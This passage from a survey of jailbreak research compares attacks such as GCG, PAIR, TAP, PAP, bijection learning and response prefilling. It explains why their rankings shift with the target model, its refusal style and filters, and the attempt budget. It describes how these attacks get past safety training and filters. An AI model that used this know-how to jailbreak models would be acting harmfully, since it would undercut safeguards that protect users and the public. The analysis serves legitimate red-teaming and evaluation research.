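The success rate of prompts built on Llama 3 fell 29.3 points when they were moved to Llama 2, although Llama 2 was easier to attack directly. Moving to an easier target should have raised the rate by 19.3 points, so building on the wrong model lowered it by 48.6 points. In the other direction, the rate fell 48.3 points, 19.3 because the target was harder and 29.0 because the prompts were built on the wrong model. Target strength alone cannot explain both drops, since each model would have to be harder to attack than the other.

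The direct results varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on Llama 3. Yang and colleagues' version of the attack was far more consistent and showed the same pattern. It succeeded on 85.2 percent of requests when built and scored on Llama 3, and on 77.8 percent when built and scored on Llama 2. Success fell to 5.2 percent on Llama 3 and 21.0 percent on Llama 2 when the attack was built on the other model.

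GCG prompts built on Llama 3 succeeded on only 17.8 percent of requests to Vicuna, even though Vicuna is one of the easiest models to jailbreak. The new version raised this to 88.2 percent, and the average over seven targets from 18.4 to 50.3 percent. The targets had not changed, so their resistance alone cannot explain the earlier failures.

Success on Llama 3 itself also rose, from 31.5 to 85.2 percent, so the higher average does not necessarily mean less overfitting. The ratio of the target average to the source rate barely changed with Llama 3 as the source, from 0.58 to 0.59, but rose from 0.40 to 0.64 with Llama 2 as the source. The new version produced stronger prompts with both sources, but it clearly improved transfer relative to source success only with Llama 2.

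The target's strength still matters. The improved prompts from Llama 3 reached only 13.5 percent on GPT-4 and 10.7 percent on Gemma. When Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes directly on Llama 2 13B, the average gain was only four points, so the fact that other models' suffixes failed on it is little evidence of overfitting. Their suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, but the target's strength is a less convincing explanation there because OpenChat-3.5 lacked the more thorough safety training.

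Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Qwen is easier to jailbreak, which could explain the difference, but suffixes that can break the harder model may also be stronger. Within a single model, some suffixes failed on the request they were built for and succeeded on others, so optimization does not always produce a prompt specific to its original request.

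### Prompt strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how the prompt and the pair of models affect transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Their 10,329 prompts came from an existing benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model responded to every prompt ten times, and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

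Let *p* be the original request, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>10</sub> the responses to its jailbroken version, and *J* the judge's score. The strength μ of the jailbreak on that model is the average score, and its success δ is the highest:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j), \qquad \delta = \max_{1\le j\le 10} J(p, r_j).$$

If one of a prompt's ten responses scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the prompt has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Large differences between responses to the same prompt were common, and nearly one prompt in five had both a response that scored 0 and one that scored 1.

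To measure the similarity of two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's internal representation of every instruction at a point 80 percent of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the nearest representations. Let *G*<sub>*A*</sub> be the set of all links from an instruction to its nearest neighbors in model *A*, and *G*<sub>*B*</sub> the same set for model *B*. The similarity is the number of links the models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

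$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If two models have 67 of the 100 neighbors of every instruction in common, they share 67 of 133 distinct links, a similarity of 0.5. Few pairs of models scored higher. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure independent of mechanisms that respond only to sensitive requests.

The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, counting a highest score of at least 0.5 as a success. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the second. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

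Across the 380 pairs, highly similar models never showed weak transfer by this measure. For dissimilar models, strength on one predicted success on the other well in some pairs and poorly in others.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it strengthens with size. But that subset contains only six models, three of which are 70B versions of Llama. The full sample of 380 pairs also contains only 190 distinct results, because it includes each combination of models in both directions and the researchers averaged the two.

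If the same prompts tend to jailbreak similar models, rankings of jailbreak methods should agree more among related models. The AUROC does not test this directly, because it compares individual prompts, not methods. Two models could have a high AUROC partly because the same requests are likely to succeed on both, even if the 33 strategies rank differently on each.

The 11-method comparison by He and colleagues gives the prediction some support. Kendall's tau between method rankings is 0.73 for the two Llama models and 0.65 for the two gpt-oss models, while the other eight pairs average 0.54. Model family is only a rough guide, though, because the ranking on gpt-oss-20b agrees as closely with the ranking on the small Llama model as with the one on gpt-oss-120b.

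Suffixes failed to transfer between the two Llama 2 models, but this does not necessarily contradict Angell and colleagues' findings. Their main experiment used a fixed set of prompts, mostly rewordings in ordinary language or simple encodings, and did not optimize a new prompt on each source model. Two models can share a weakness to such prompts without sharing a weakness to token strings fitted to one of them.

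Similar models often share training data or ancestry, so the correlation could have another cause. To test whether similarity itself increases transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make source models more similar to their targets, training each source model as a "student" to imitate its target, the "teacher". They trained three students, each from a different model family than its teacher, on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals, to preserve its safety training, but none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

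Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for one pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two. Average success on the teacher also rose for all three pairs among prompts that were strong on the student. This increase appeared with both the existing prompts and new suffixes optimized on the students.

The experiment is also evidence that weak transfer does not only reflect a stronger target, because transfer improved while the target models, the teachers, stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that similarity alone caused the improvement. There were only three pairs, each trained once, and distillation may change more about a student than this measure of similarity captures. Training can also change which prompts enter the average, because the set of prompts that count as strong depends on the student. Finally, transfer did not closely follow the similarity scores during training.

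### Default settings that suit one model

Maple and colleagues show how choosing attack settings on one model can lead to method overfitting. Besides PAIR, they tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code through examples, then sends the request in that code. They varied how many of the 26 letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples the target receives. They ran the resulting 36 configurations on 100 HarmBench requests to each of three models.

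They propose two measures to report alongside the best success rate. The variant sensitivity measure, VSM, is how far the best configuration stands above the average one, as a share of the best:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when a few do far better than the rest. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. The results were:

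| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best configuration of bijection learning succeeds 17 to 81 percent of the time depending on the target, and on each target that rate is at least five times the average across its configurations. When each attack uses its best configuration, bijection learning beats PAIR on Mistral-7B and loses to it on Qwen3-0.6B, but PAIR wins on both when the comparison uses averages.

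Both measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations that leave all 26 letters unchanged average 66 percent, and the other thirty average 6 percent. With only those six, the VSM would fall from 0.80 to 0.19. Union coverage can only grow as researchers add configurations, partly because each one gives the attack another attempt.

If all 26 letters stay the same, the request is not in code, so the 81 percent comes from prompts that do not use the attack's central idea. Among configurations that change any letters, the highest success rates are 28 percent on Mistral-7B, 8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 4 percent on Qwen3-0.6B.

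The following table shows the success rates, in percent, that bijection learning would have had on all three models if its developers had picked its default settings on just one of them. Two configurations tied for best on Llama-3.1-8B, and the table uses the one that did better on Mistral-7B.

| Settings chosen on | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 37 | 1 |
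| Qwen3-0.6B | 70 | 52 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 33 | 17 |

The two best configurations on Mistral-7B differ by one success in 100 requests, which is well within chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of them succeeds on 1 percent of requests and the other on 17 percent. A developer choosing between them on Mistral-7B would have no good reason to prefer either, but the choice could decide whether the attack ranks above or below a rival on Llama-3.1-8B.

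PAIR's settings carried over better. The same template and number of rounds did best on both targets, and after three rounds the three templates ranked in the same order on both. An attack can therefore be sensitive to its settings on one model even if the best settings stay the same across targets.

An attack's design, like its settings, can overfit to one target. ReCode, He and colleagues' method, rewrites a request, makes random changes to its characters and wraps the result in program code. Removing the code wrapper raised ReCode's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46 to 57 percent but lowered it on the other four targets, from 85 to 49 percent on GPT-5, for example. If the researchers had developed ReCode only on Claude, they might well have left the wrapper out. Without it, ReCode would have kept first place on Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro but dropped to second on GPT-5, one request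 behind TAP, and to third on both gpt-oss models.

Some methods keep most of their advantage on a new target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an attack that learns from experience which instructions to combine. One version trained on Llama 3 succeeded 55.5 percent of the time on Mistral without retraining, compared with 56.7 percent when trained on Mistral. A second version, which balanced new and proven combinations differently, kept 86 percent of its success rate. Both versions also beat WildTeaming, a rival method, when transferred in either direction between the two models. This evidence covers only one pair of models, but it shows that developing an attack on one target does not always cause severe overfitting.

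### Direct and transfer results in one ranking

A leaderboard that combines direct and transfer attacks makes it hard to identify which kind of overfitting lowered a method's rank. A direct attack builds its prompts on the new target, so prompt overfitting to an earlier target cannot explain a poor result. The attack's design or settings may suit other models better, or the new target may be more resistant. A transfer attack can do badly for any of these reasons, or because its prompts are overfitted to an earlier target.

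In JailbreakBench, GCG scores much lower on GPT-4 than on Vicuna. Part of the gap may come from GPT-4's greater resistance and part from reusing prompts fitted to Vicuna. Only OpenAI could separate the two causes, by running GCG directly on GPT-4. PAIR, however, can build new prompts from GPT-4's replies, so the difference between the two methods' GPT-4 scores partly reflects what access each one needs.

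The near-tie in HarmBench between GCG and the transfer version of TAP has the same problem. GCG built its prompts on each target model, while Mazeika and colleagues built the TAP prompts on GPT-4 and reused them. The TAP result is the relevant one for a team that wants to reuse old prompts on a new model. GCG's average only indicates what the team might achieve by running the optimization again.

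## How differences in refusal and ability favor different attacks

Fixed templates also change rank, which tuning to one model cannot explain, so targets must differ in ways that help some attacks more than others. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open-weight models. Role-play, prompt injection and GCG did best regardless of the models' size or design, but individual models also had their own weaknesses to particular techniques.

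Such weaknesses could come from how a model refuses, what its safety training covered, which filters surround it or how capable it is. Researchers have isolated a few of these causes by changing only one thing about a target. The evidence for the others comes from patterns across models that differ in many ways at once.

### Refusals as feedback

Attacks that use the target's replies to guide their search need those replies to differ. If the target gives the same one-sentence refusal to ten rewordings of a request, the replies show that every prompt failed but not which came closest. If one reply instead names the phrase that caused the refusal and another supplies some background, the attack can use those details in the next prompt. Uniform refusals don't hinder fixed templates or random variation, because these methods don't use the wording of the replies.

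He and colleagues suggest that uniform refusals may have hurt AutoDAN-Turbo, which picks its next strategy based on the target's latest response. Its success rate fell from about 90 percent on the two Llama 3.1 models to 38.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b and 16.0 percent on gpt-oss-120b, whose refusals are highly uniform. This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers did not vary the refusals to test it.

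Their other results only partly fit the conjecture. PAIR and TAP, which also use the target's replies, did much worse on the gpt-oss models, while CodeAttack's fixed templates kept most of their success. But the success rate of DeepInception's fixed templates fell to zero on gpt-oss-120b, and uniform refusals cannot explain that.

Nor do all attacks that use feedback fail on these models. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested four of them on gpt-oss-20b with the JailbreakBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 4 percent and TAP on 6 percent, but DAGR, which also searches for a single prompt, reached 87 percent, and X-Teaming, which works through a whole conversation, reached 76 percent. (With HarmBench requests, PAIR and TAP appear to do well on gpt-oss-20b and badly on GPT-4.1-mini. The other three request lists give the opposite result, so two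 columns of the published table have probably changed places.)

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defense, ProAct, that changes the feedback an attack receives without changing the target model. When the target refuses, a second model writes a harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, and a third checks that it is convincing. The attack receives this text instead of the refusal, counts it as a success and stops.

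Changing only what a model returns when it refuses can reorder attacks. ProAct, a defense that makes this change, cut X-Teaming's success rate from 94 to 28 percent and DAGR's from 88 to 33 percent on GPT-4.1-mini with the JailbreakBench requests, which put DAGR ahead. The order also reversed with requests from AIR-Bench, a list based on regulations and company policies, but not with the other two lists.

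This does not confirm the conjecture about AutoDAN-Turbo, because a false success ends the search, whereas a uniform refusal lets it continue. Zhao and colleagues argue that standard refusals help these attacks, which can use each one as a cue to change the prompt. Both ideas could be true, since a refusal can show that a prompt failed without showing how to improve it. A direct test would replace all of one model's refusals with a single fixed sentence and rerun the same attacks.

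Training can affect how uniform refusals are. According to *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refuses outright and sometimes plays along with a role-play but avoids giving the harmful information. The paper compares two ways of training the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to a plain one. Training on specific output text seemed to make the responses less varied, while training on the model's internal representations produced more explanations and more dodging. The comparison was qualitative and did not measure whether either style helps a search-based attack.

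### Safe completions and partial answers

Developers have also been moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. OpenAI's version, used for GPT-5, is the safe completion, an answer that helps as far as the safety policy allows.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) criticizes the older approach of training models to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a technical question whose purpose was unclear, but refused a more suspicious-sounding prompt that asked for the same information.

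Safe-completion training rewards the response instead. One model scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because its helpfulness, *h*, is low. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might, for example, have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and so earn 0.6. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safer alternative.

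This training could change the ranking of attacks. Attacks that hide the purpose of a request should lose some of their advantage, because the reward depends on what the model's answer reveals. Partial answers may also mislead attacks that search by scoring replies. An answer that stays on topic but leaves out everything dangerous could get a middling score, and the search could then waste attempts refining a prompt that will never get further. But partial answers could also help a search by showing which approach gets the fullest response.

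Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was malicious. Its failures were milder. In a separate human evaluation on prompts about illicit behavior, it gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

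However, the prompts came from ordinary use rather than jailbreak searches, so any effect on the ranking of attacks is an inference. In the four-method comparison by He and colleagues, TAP came first on GPT-5 but no higher than third on the two gpt-oss models. This is evidence against the idea that safe completions badly mislead searches, but it is weak because GPT-5 differs from the gpt-oss models in many other ways.

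### Training on known disguises

Once an attack is public, developers can train their models on its prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions from public PAIR datasets, then trains the model to refuse the disguised version exactly as it refuses the plain one. Such training should weaken fixed rewordings most, because their form never changes and a model that has learned to recognize it can refuse later uses too. An attack that searches for new wording can still find some that the training missed.

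*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of recent Claude models, is consistent with this. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in the first version, published in June 2026, and added Fable 5.1 in a later revision. The 7,826 harmful requests covered ten categories and 55 subcategories.

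Besides TAP and PAIR, Franco used two attacks that receive no feedback. PAP, short for Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, rewrites each request once using a persuasion technique. The other, h4rm3l, applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, splitting it up or adding a role-play. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. A success counted only if at least four of the five judged the response harmful. The success rates, in percent of attempts, were:

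| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
| PAP | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| h4rm3l | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked. The h4rm3l rates count each disguise as a separate attempt, but counting by request would change little. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, h4rm3l would have succeeded on only 1 percent of the requests.

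The other three attacks, PAIR, TAP and PAP, produced 94 percent of the confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 97 percent on Fable 5. PAP does not adapt to the target. PAIR and TAP alone produced 76 percent on Opus 4.8 and 92 percent on Fable 5.

Franco credits safety training with making the well-known disguises ineffective. That is plausible, but the study tested finished models through their public interfaces, so it could not separate the effect of training from that of other safeguards. Fixed templates still work on some other targets. In He and colleagues' experiment, CodeAttack did far better on gpt-oss-120b than on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

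The Claude models differ most in their resistance to persuasion. TAP leads PAP, a persuasion-based attack, by 5.5 points on Opus 4.8 and 4.6 on Fable 5, but by only 1.1 on Fable 5.1. For requests about criminal and economic harm, PAP leads TAP by 15.7 percent to 11.3 on Fable 5.1 but trails it by 4.9 percent to 11.5 on Opus 4.8.

Some of the differences between the models come from how often they respond. Opus 4.8 returned text for 91 percent of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 for 76 percent and Fable 5 for 56 percent. Among the attempts that returned text, TAP's success rates are similar, at 10.1 percent on Opus 4.8, 9.7 on Fable 5 and 12.1 on Fable 5.1. PAP's remain far apart, at 3.1, 0.7 and 9.5 percent. Fable 5's low response rate therefore helps protect it from both attacks but does not explain its unusual resistance to persuasion. This correction is rough because each model answered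 a different set of prompts.

The results for Fable 5.1 also come from a different attacker model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help every attack about equally, whereas PAP's success rate rose about 18-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and TAP's less than twofold. But PAP gets only one chance to write a persuasive prompt, while TAP can improve a weak one, so the new attacker could have helped PAP more. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show whether it did.

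PAIR's results also need care because its runs covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5. In the table, TAP beats PAIR on both models. When TAP's results are weighted by the categories PAIR covered, TAP scores about 8.7 percent on Opus 4.8, which is still ahead of PAIR, but only 3.7 percent on Fable 5, which is one percentage point behind. The incomplete runs may therefore hide a rank reversal between the two models, though the weighting is approximate and the gaps are small.

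### The effect of the alignment method

Developers use several training methods to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, then uses that model's scores as rewards.

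*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. The most informative comparison is between Zephyr-7B with only SFT and the same model after DPO.

Encoding the requests in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits, raised the success rate from 80 to 96 percent on the SFT version but lowered it from 20 to 12 percent on the DPO version.

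These prompts also included an instruction about how the answer should begin. Without it, the Base64 attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on all seven models, so its high success rate depended on combining the encoding with the instruction. When added to an attack that uses an optimized string of tokens, the same instruction raised the success rate from 54 to 95 percent on the SFT version but lowered it from 33 to 19 percent on the DPO version.

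Because the DPO version started as the SFT version, the extra training must have caused these reversals. But that training also used new data, so DPO itself may not be the cause. The evidence on RLHF is weaker still. The two Llama models trained with it varied least from prompt to prompt, but their base models and training data also differed from Zephyr's.

### Filters and other safeguards around the model

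Many deployed systems use separate filters to check the user's prompt, the model's response or both. An attack then has to get past the filters as well as the model's own refusal training, and a prompt that gets past one may still be stopped by the other.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding different safeguards to GPT-4.1-mini. One was a reminder in the system prompt to respond responsibly, another a filter that checks the user's intent, and the third a group of models that reviews the response. Averaged over four lists of requests, the success rates in percent were:

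| Added safeguard | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 91 |
| Reminder | 33 | 80 |
| Input filter | 55 | 66 |
| Output filter | 46 | 15 |

X-Teaming has a small lead over DAGR on the unprotected model and a 47-point lead with the reminder in the system prompt. With the output filter, it trails by 31 points. The underlying model is the same throughout, so the safeguards caused the changes in order. The scores come from each attack program's own reports, so the gap in any one row may partly reflect different standards of success, but those differences matter less for changes from row to row.

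It is less clear why the safeguards affect the two attacks so differently. X-Teaming spreads a request over several messages, each of which may look harmless to an input filter. Successful X-Teaming and DAGR attacks both end in harmful responses that an output filter can catch, so this does not explain why the output filter stops X-Teaming so much more often.

Services also differ in whether they let users supply the beginning of the model's response. Li and colleagues placed the same kind of misleading text either at the end of the prompt or at the start of the response. It raised success rates by 2.8 to 5.0 percent in the prompt and by 34.6 to 41.4 percent in the response. An attack that relies on this feature could rank near the top on a service that offers it, but would be impossible to run on one that doesn't.

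### Ability as a weakness and a defense

A coded request can succeed only if the target can decode it. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) argues that greater ability can create new weaknesses, because stronger models can handle more encodings and follow more complicated instructions. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one cipher attack gets only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but works on some later models.

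Maple and colleagues' results for bijection learning partly fit this argument. Codes that changed any letters worked better on Mistral-7B than on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. But they also worked better on Mistral-7B than on the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B, so the models probably differed in more than their ability to decode.

Decoding a request can also leave a model less able to do the task itself. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures how much worse models do on ordinary benchmarks when a jailbreak surrounds the question. Complex ciphers hurt the weaker models much more than the stronger ones. A weak target may therefore accept a coded request but give an answer too poor to count as a success. A cipher attack could rise in the rankings as targets learn to decode it, then fall once safety training covers requests written in that cipher.

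The pattern is reversed for attacks that rely on persuasion. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models, with 29 models as targets. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The researchers first retrained the attacker models to remove their refusals, so that an attacker's reluctance to help would not make the target seem more resistant.

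To measure ability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Let *c*<sub>*a*</sub> be the attacker's score and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> the target's, each between 0 and 1. The capability gap is the difference in log odds,

$$\delta = \ln\frac{c_a}{1-c_a} - \ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}.$$

It is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. For each pair, the researchers took the highest success rate among the attacks they had run and modeled its log odds as a straight line:

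$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = k\delta + b.$$

The median fit, which leaves out four early Llama models, has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 0.60, the predicted success rate falls from 80 percent on a target that scores 0.30 to 31 percent on one that scores 0.60, and then to 8 percent on one that scores 0.80.

One possible reason is that more capable models are better at working out what a user really wants. The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on social science subjects, as one would expect if persuasion matters. But these are correlations, and newer models often have better safety training as well as greater ability.

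The four early Llama models suggest that safety training could matter a lot. They resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to how Meta trained them. Fable 5.1 may be an exception in the other direction. It was much easier to persuade than its predecessor, but the attacker also changed, so the comparison is uncertain.

In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, PAIR and TAP did better than PAP and Crescendo overall but had lower success rates on the more robust targets. In Franco's study, by contrast, TAP beat PAP on all three Claude models. The two studies used different versions of PAP. Panfilov and colleagues tried 25 persuasion strategies on each request, while Franco's version made only one attempt.

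The capability gap may also affect how methods that use an attacker model rank against those that don't. A leaderboard usually gives the same attacker model to every method that needs one, and stronger targets can be more capable than that model. CodeAttack and Best-of-N don't use an attacker model, so they could rise in the rankings on stronger targets even if the other methods' search procedures were just as good.

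This is another possible explanation for AutoDAN-Turbo's fall on the gpt-oss models, because He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. But the gap alone does not explain their results. Llama 3.1 70B scores higher than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B scores lower, yet TAP did slightly better on the larger Llama. He and colleagues also repeated runs with Mistral-7B, but it is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, so those runs cannot show whether a much stronger attacker would have restored AutoDAN-Turbo's success.

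## How the number of attempts changes the order

Most attacks succeed more often with more attempts, but some gain far more than others. The ranking on a single target can therefore depend on the target-call budget, which is the maximum number of responses an attack may get from the target for one request. Even when every attack has the same budget, its size also affects how rankings differ between targets.

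### From one try to many

Suppose an attack has probability *p* of succeeding on a particular request each time it tries, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If *p* is 0.01, this comes to 1 percent for one try, 63 percent for 100 tries and 98 percent for 392.

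Requests differ in how easily they succeed. If request *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the expected success rate at a budget of *K* tries is the average over all *n* requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big].$$

Two attacks with the same average success rate on a single try can have different rates when they get more tries. An attack that always succeeds on 20 percent of requests and never on the others has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20 percent however many tries it gets. An attack with a 20 percent chance of success on every request also starts at 20 percent, but it reaches 89 percent with ten independent tries.

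The formula suits attacks such as Best-of-N, which draw each variation independently, but not PAIR or TAP, which base later prompts on the target's earlier replies. The success rates of PAIR and TAP also rise with the number of attempts, but the shape of the rise depends on how well they use those replies.

### One response against 392

Comparisons with unequal budgets can give one attack a large advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that set 392 responses from Generation Exploitation against one from GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. On Llama 2 13B, the reported success rates were 89 percent for Generation Exploitation and 31 percent for GCG.

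The 392 responses to each request came from sampling eight times under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG optimized its suffix for 500 steps and then sampled one response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also score GCG on the best of 392 responses, generated with suffixes from different steps of its search.

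They then tested how much the 49 settings mattered separately from the number of responses. Using the original study's 100 requests, they sampled 49 responses per request from Llama 2 7B and 13B under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, but the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

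The two rates behaved differently because raising the temperature changed how success was spread over the requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the average success rate for one response. With 49 responses, however, a small chance was often enough to produce at least one success.

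Repeating a request can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, without altering them. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88 percent on this model, also based on about 50 responses, and most of the others were below 60 percent.

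The 83 and 88 percent come from different judges, so the gap between them means little. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly forbidden, which makes both figures too high as measures of harm. Still, the earlier comparison had reported only 31 percent for a single response to the plain requests. Much of a jailbreak's apparent strength on this list could come from repetition, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores a new method on its best response also report the result of resampling the plain request. (A judge that occasionally accepts a harmless response also has more chances to do so over many tries.)

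### Success curves that cross

Giving every attack the same budget removes this kind of advantage, but someone still has to choose the budget. In the 11-method comparison by He and colleagues, TAP led Best-of-N on Llama 3.1 8B by 60.5 percent to 43.5 percent with five calls to the target. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0 percent to 91.5 percent.

Fixed-template methods are an extreme case because they run out of templates. CodeAttack's first template alone succeeded on 62 percent of requests to the same model, and PAIR and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to exceed that rate. But CodeAttack has only eight templates, and it finished half a percentage point behind Best-of-N.

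He and colleagues also ranked the eight methods without fixed templates at several budgets. These success rates, in percent, are averages over five targets with the JailbreakBench requests:

| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
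| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

PAIR comes last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. ReNeLLM is first throughout. Kendall's tau between the rankings at 1 and 100 calls is 0.5, so a quarter of the pairs of methods change order. The same eight methods have an average tau of 0.54 between targets when each method gets 100 calls. Changing the budget from 1 to 100 calls therefore reorders these methods about as much as changing the target does.

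Some crossings are too small to trust. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM's average success rate is 0.7 points above TAP's with 10 calls, 1.0 point below with 15 and 0.3 points above with 20. He and colleagues checked their 11-method results on two targets by repeatedly resampling the list of requests. The overall shapes of the curves held up, but the uncertainty ranges of some methods overlapped at individual budgets. The check reused the same attack runs, so it doesn't account for chance variation between runs.

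### Why an equal budget can still reorder attacks

A shared budget also does not guarantee the same order on every target. Suppose attack A succeeds with probability 0.30 per try on 60 percent of requests and never succeeds on the rest. Attack B succeeds with probability 0.05 per try on every request. A second target is harder and halves both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025. The formula gives these success rates, in percent:

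| Tries | A, easier target | B, easier target | A, harder target | B, harder target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 40 | 48 | 22 |
| 25 | 60 | 72 | 59 | 47 |
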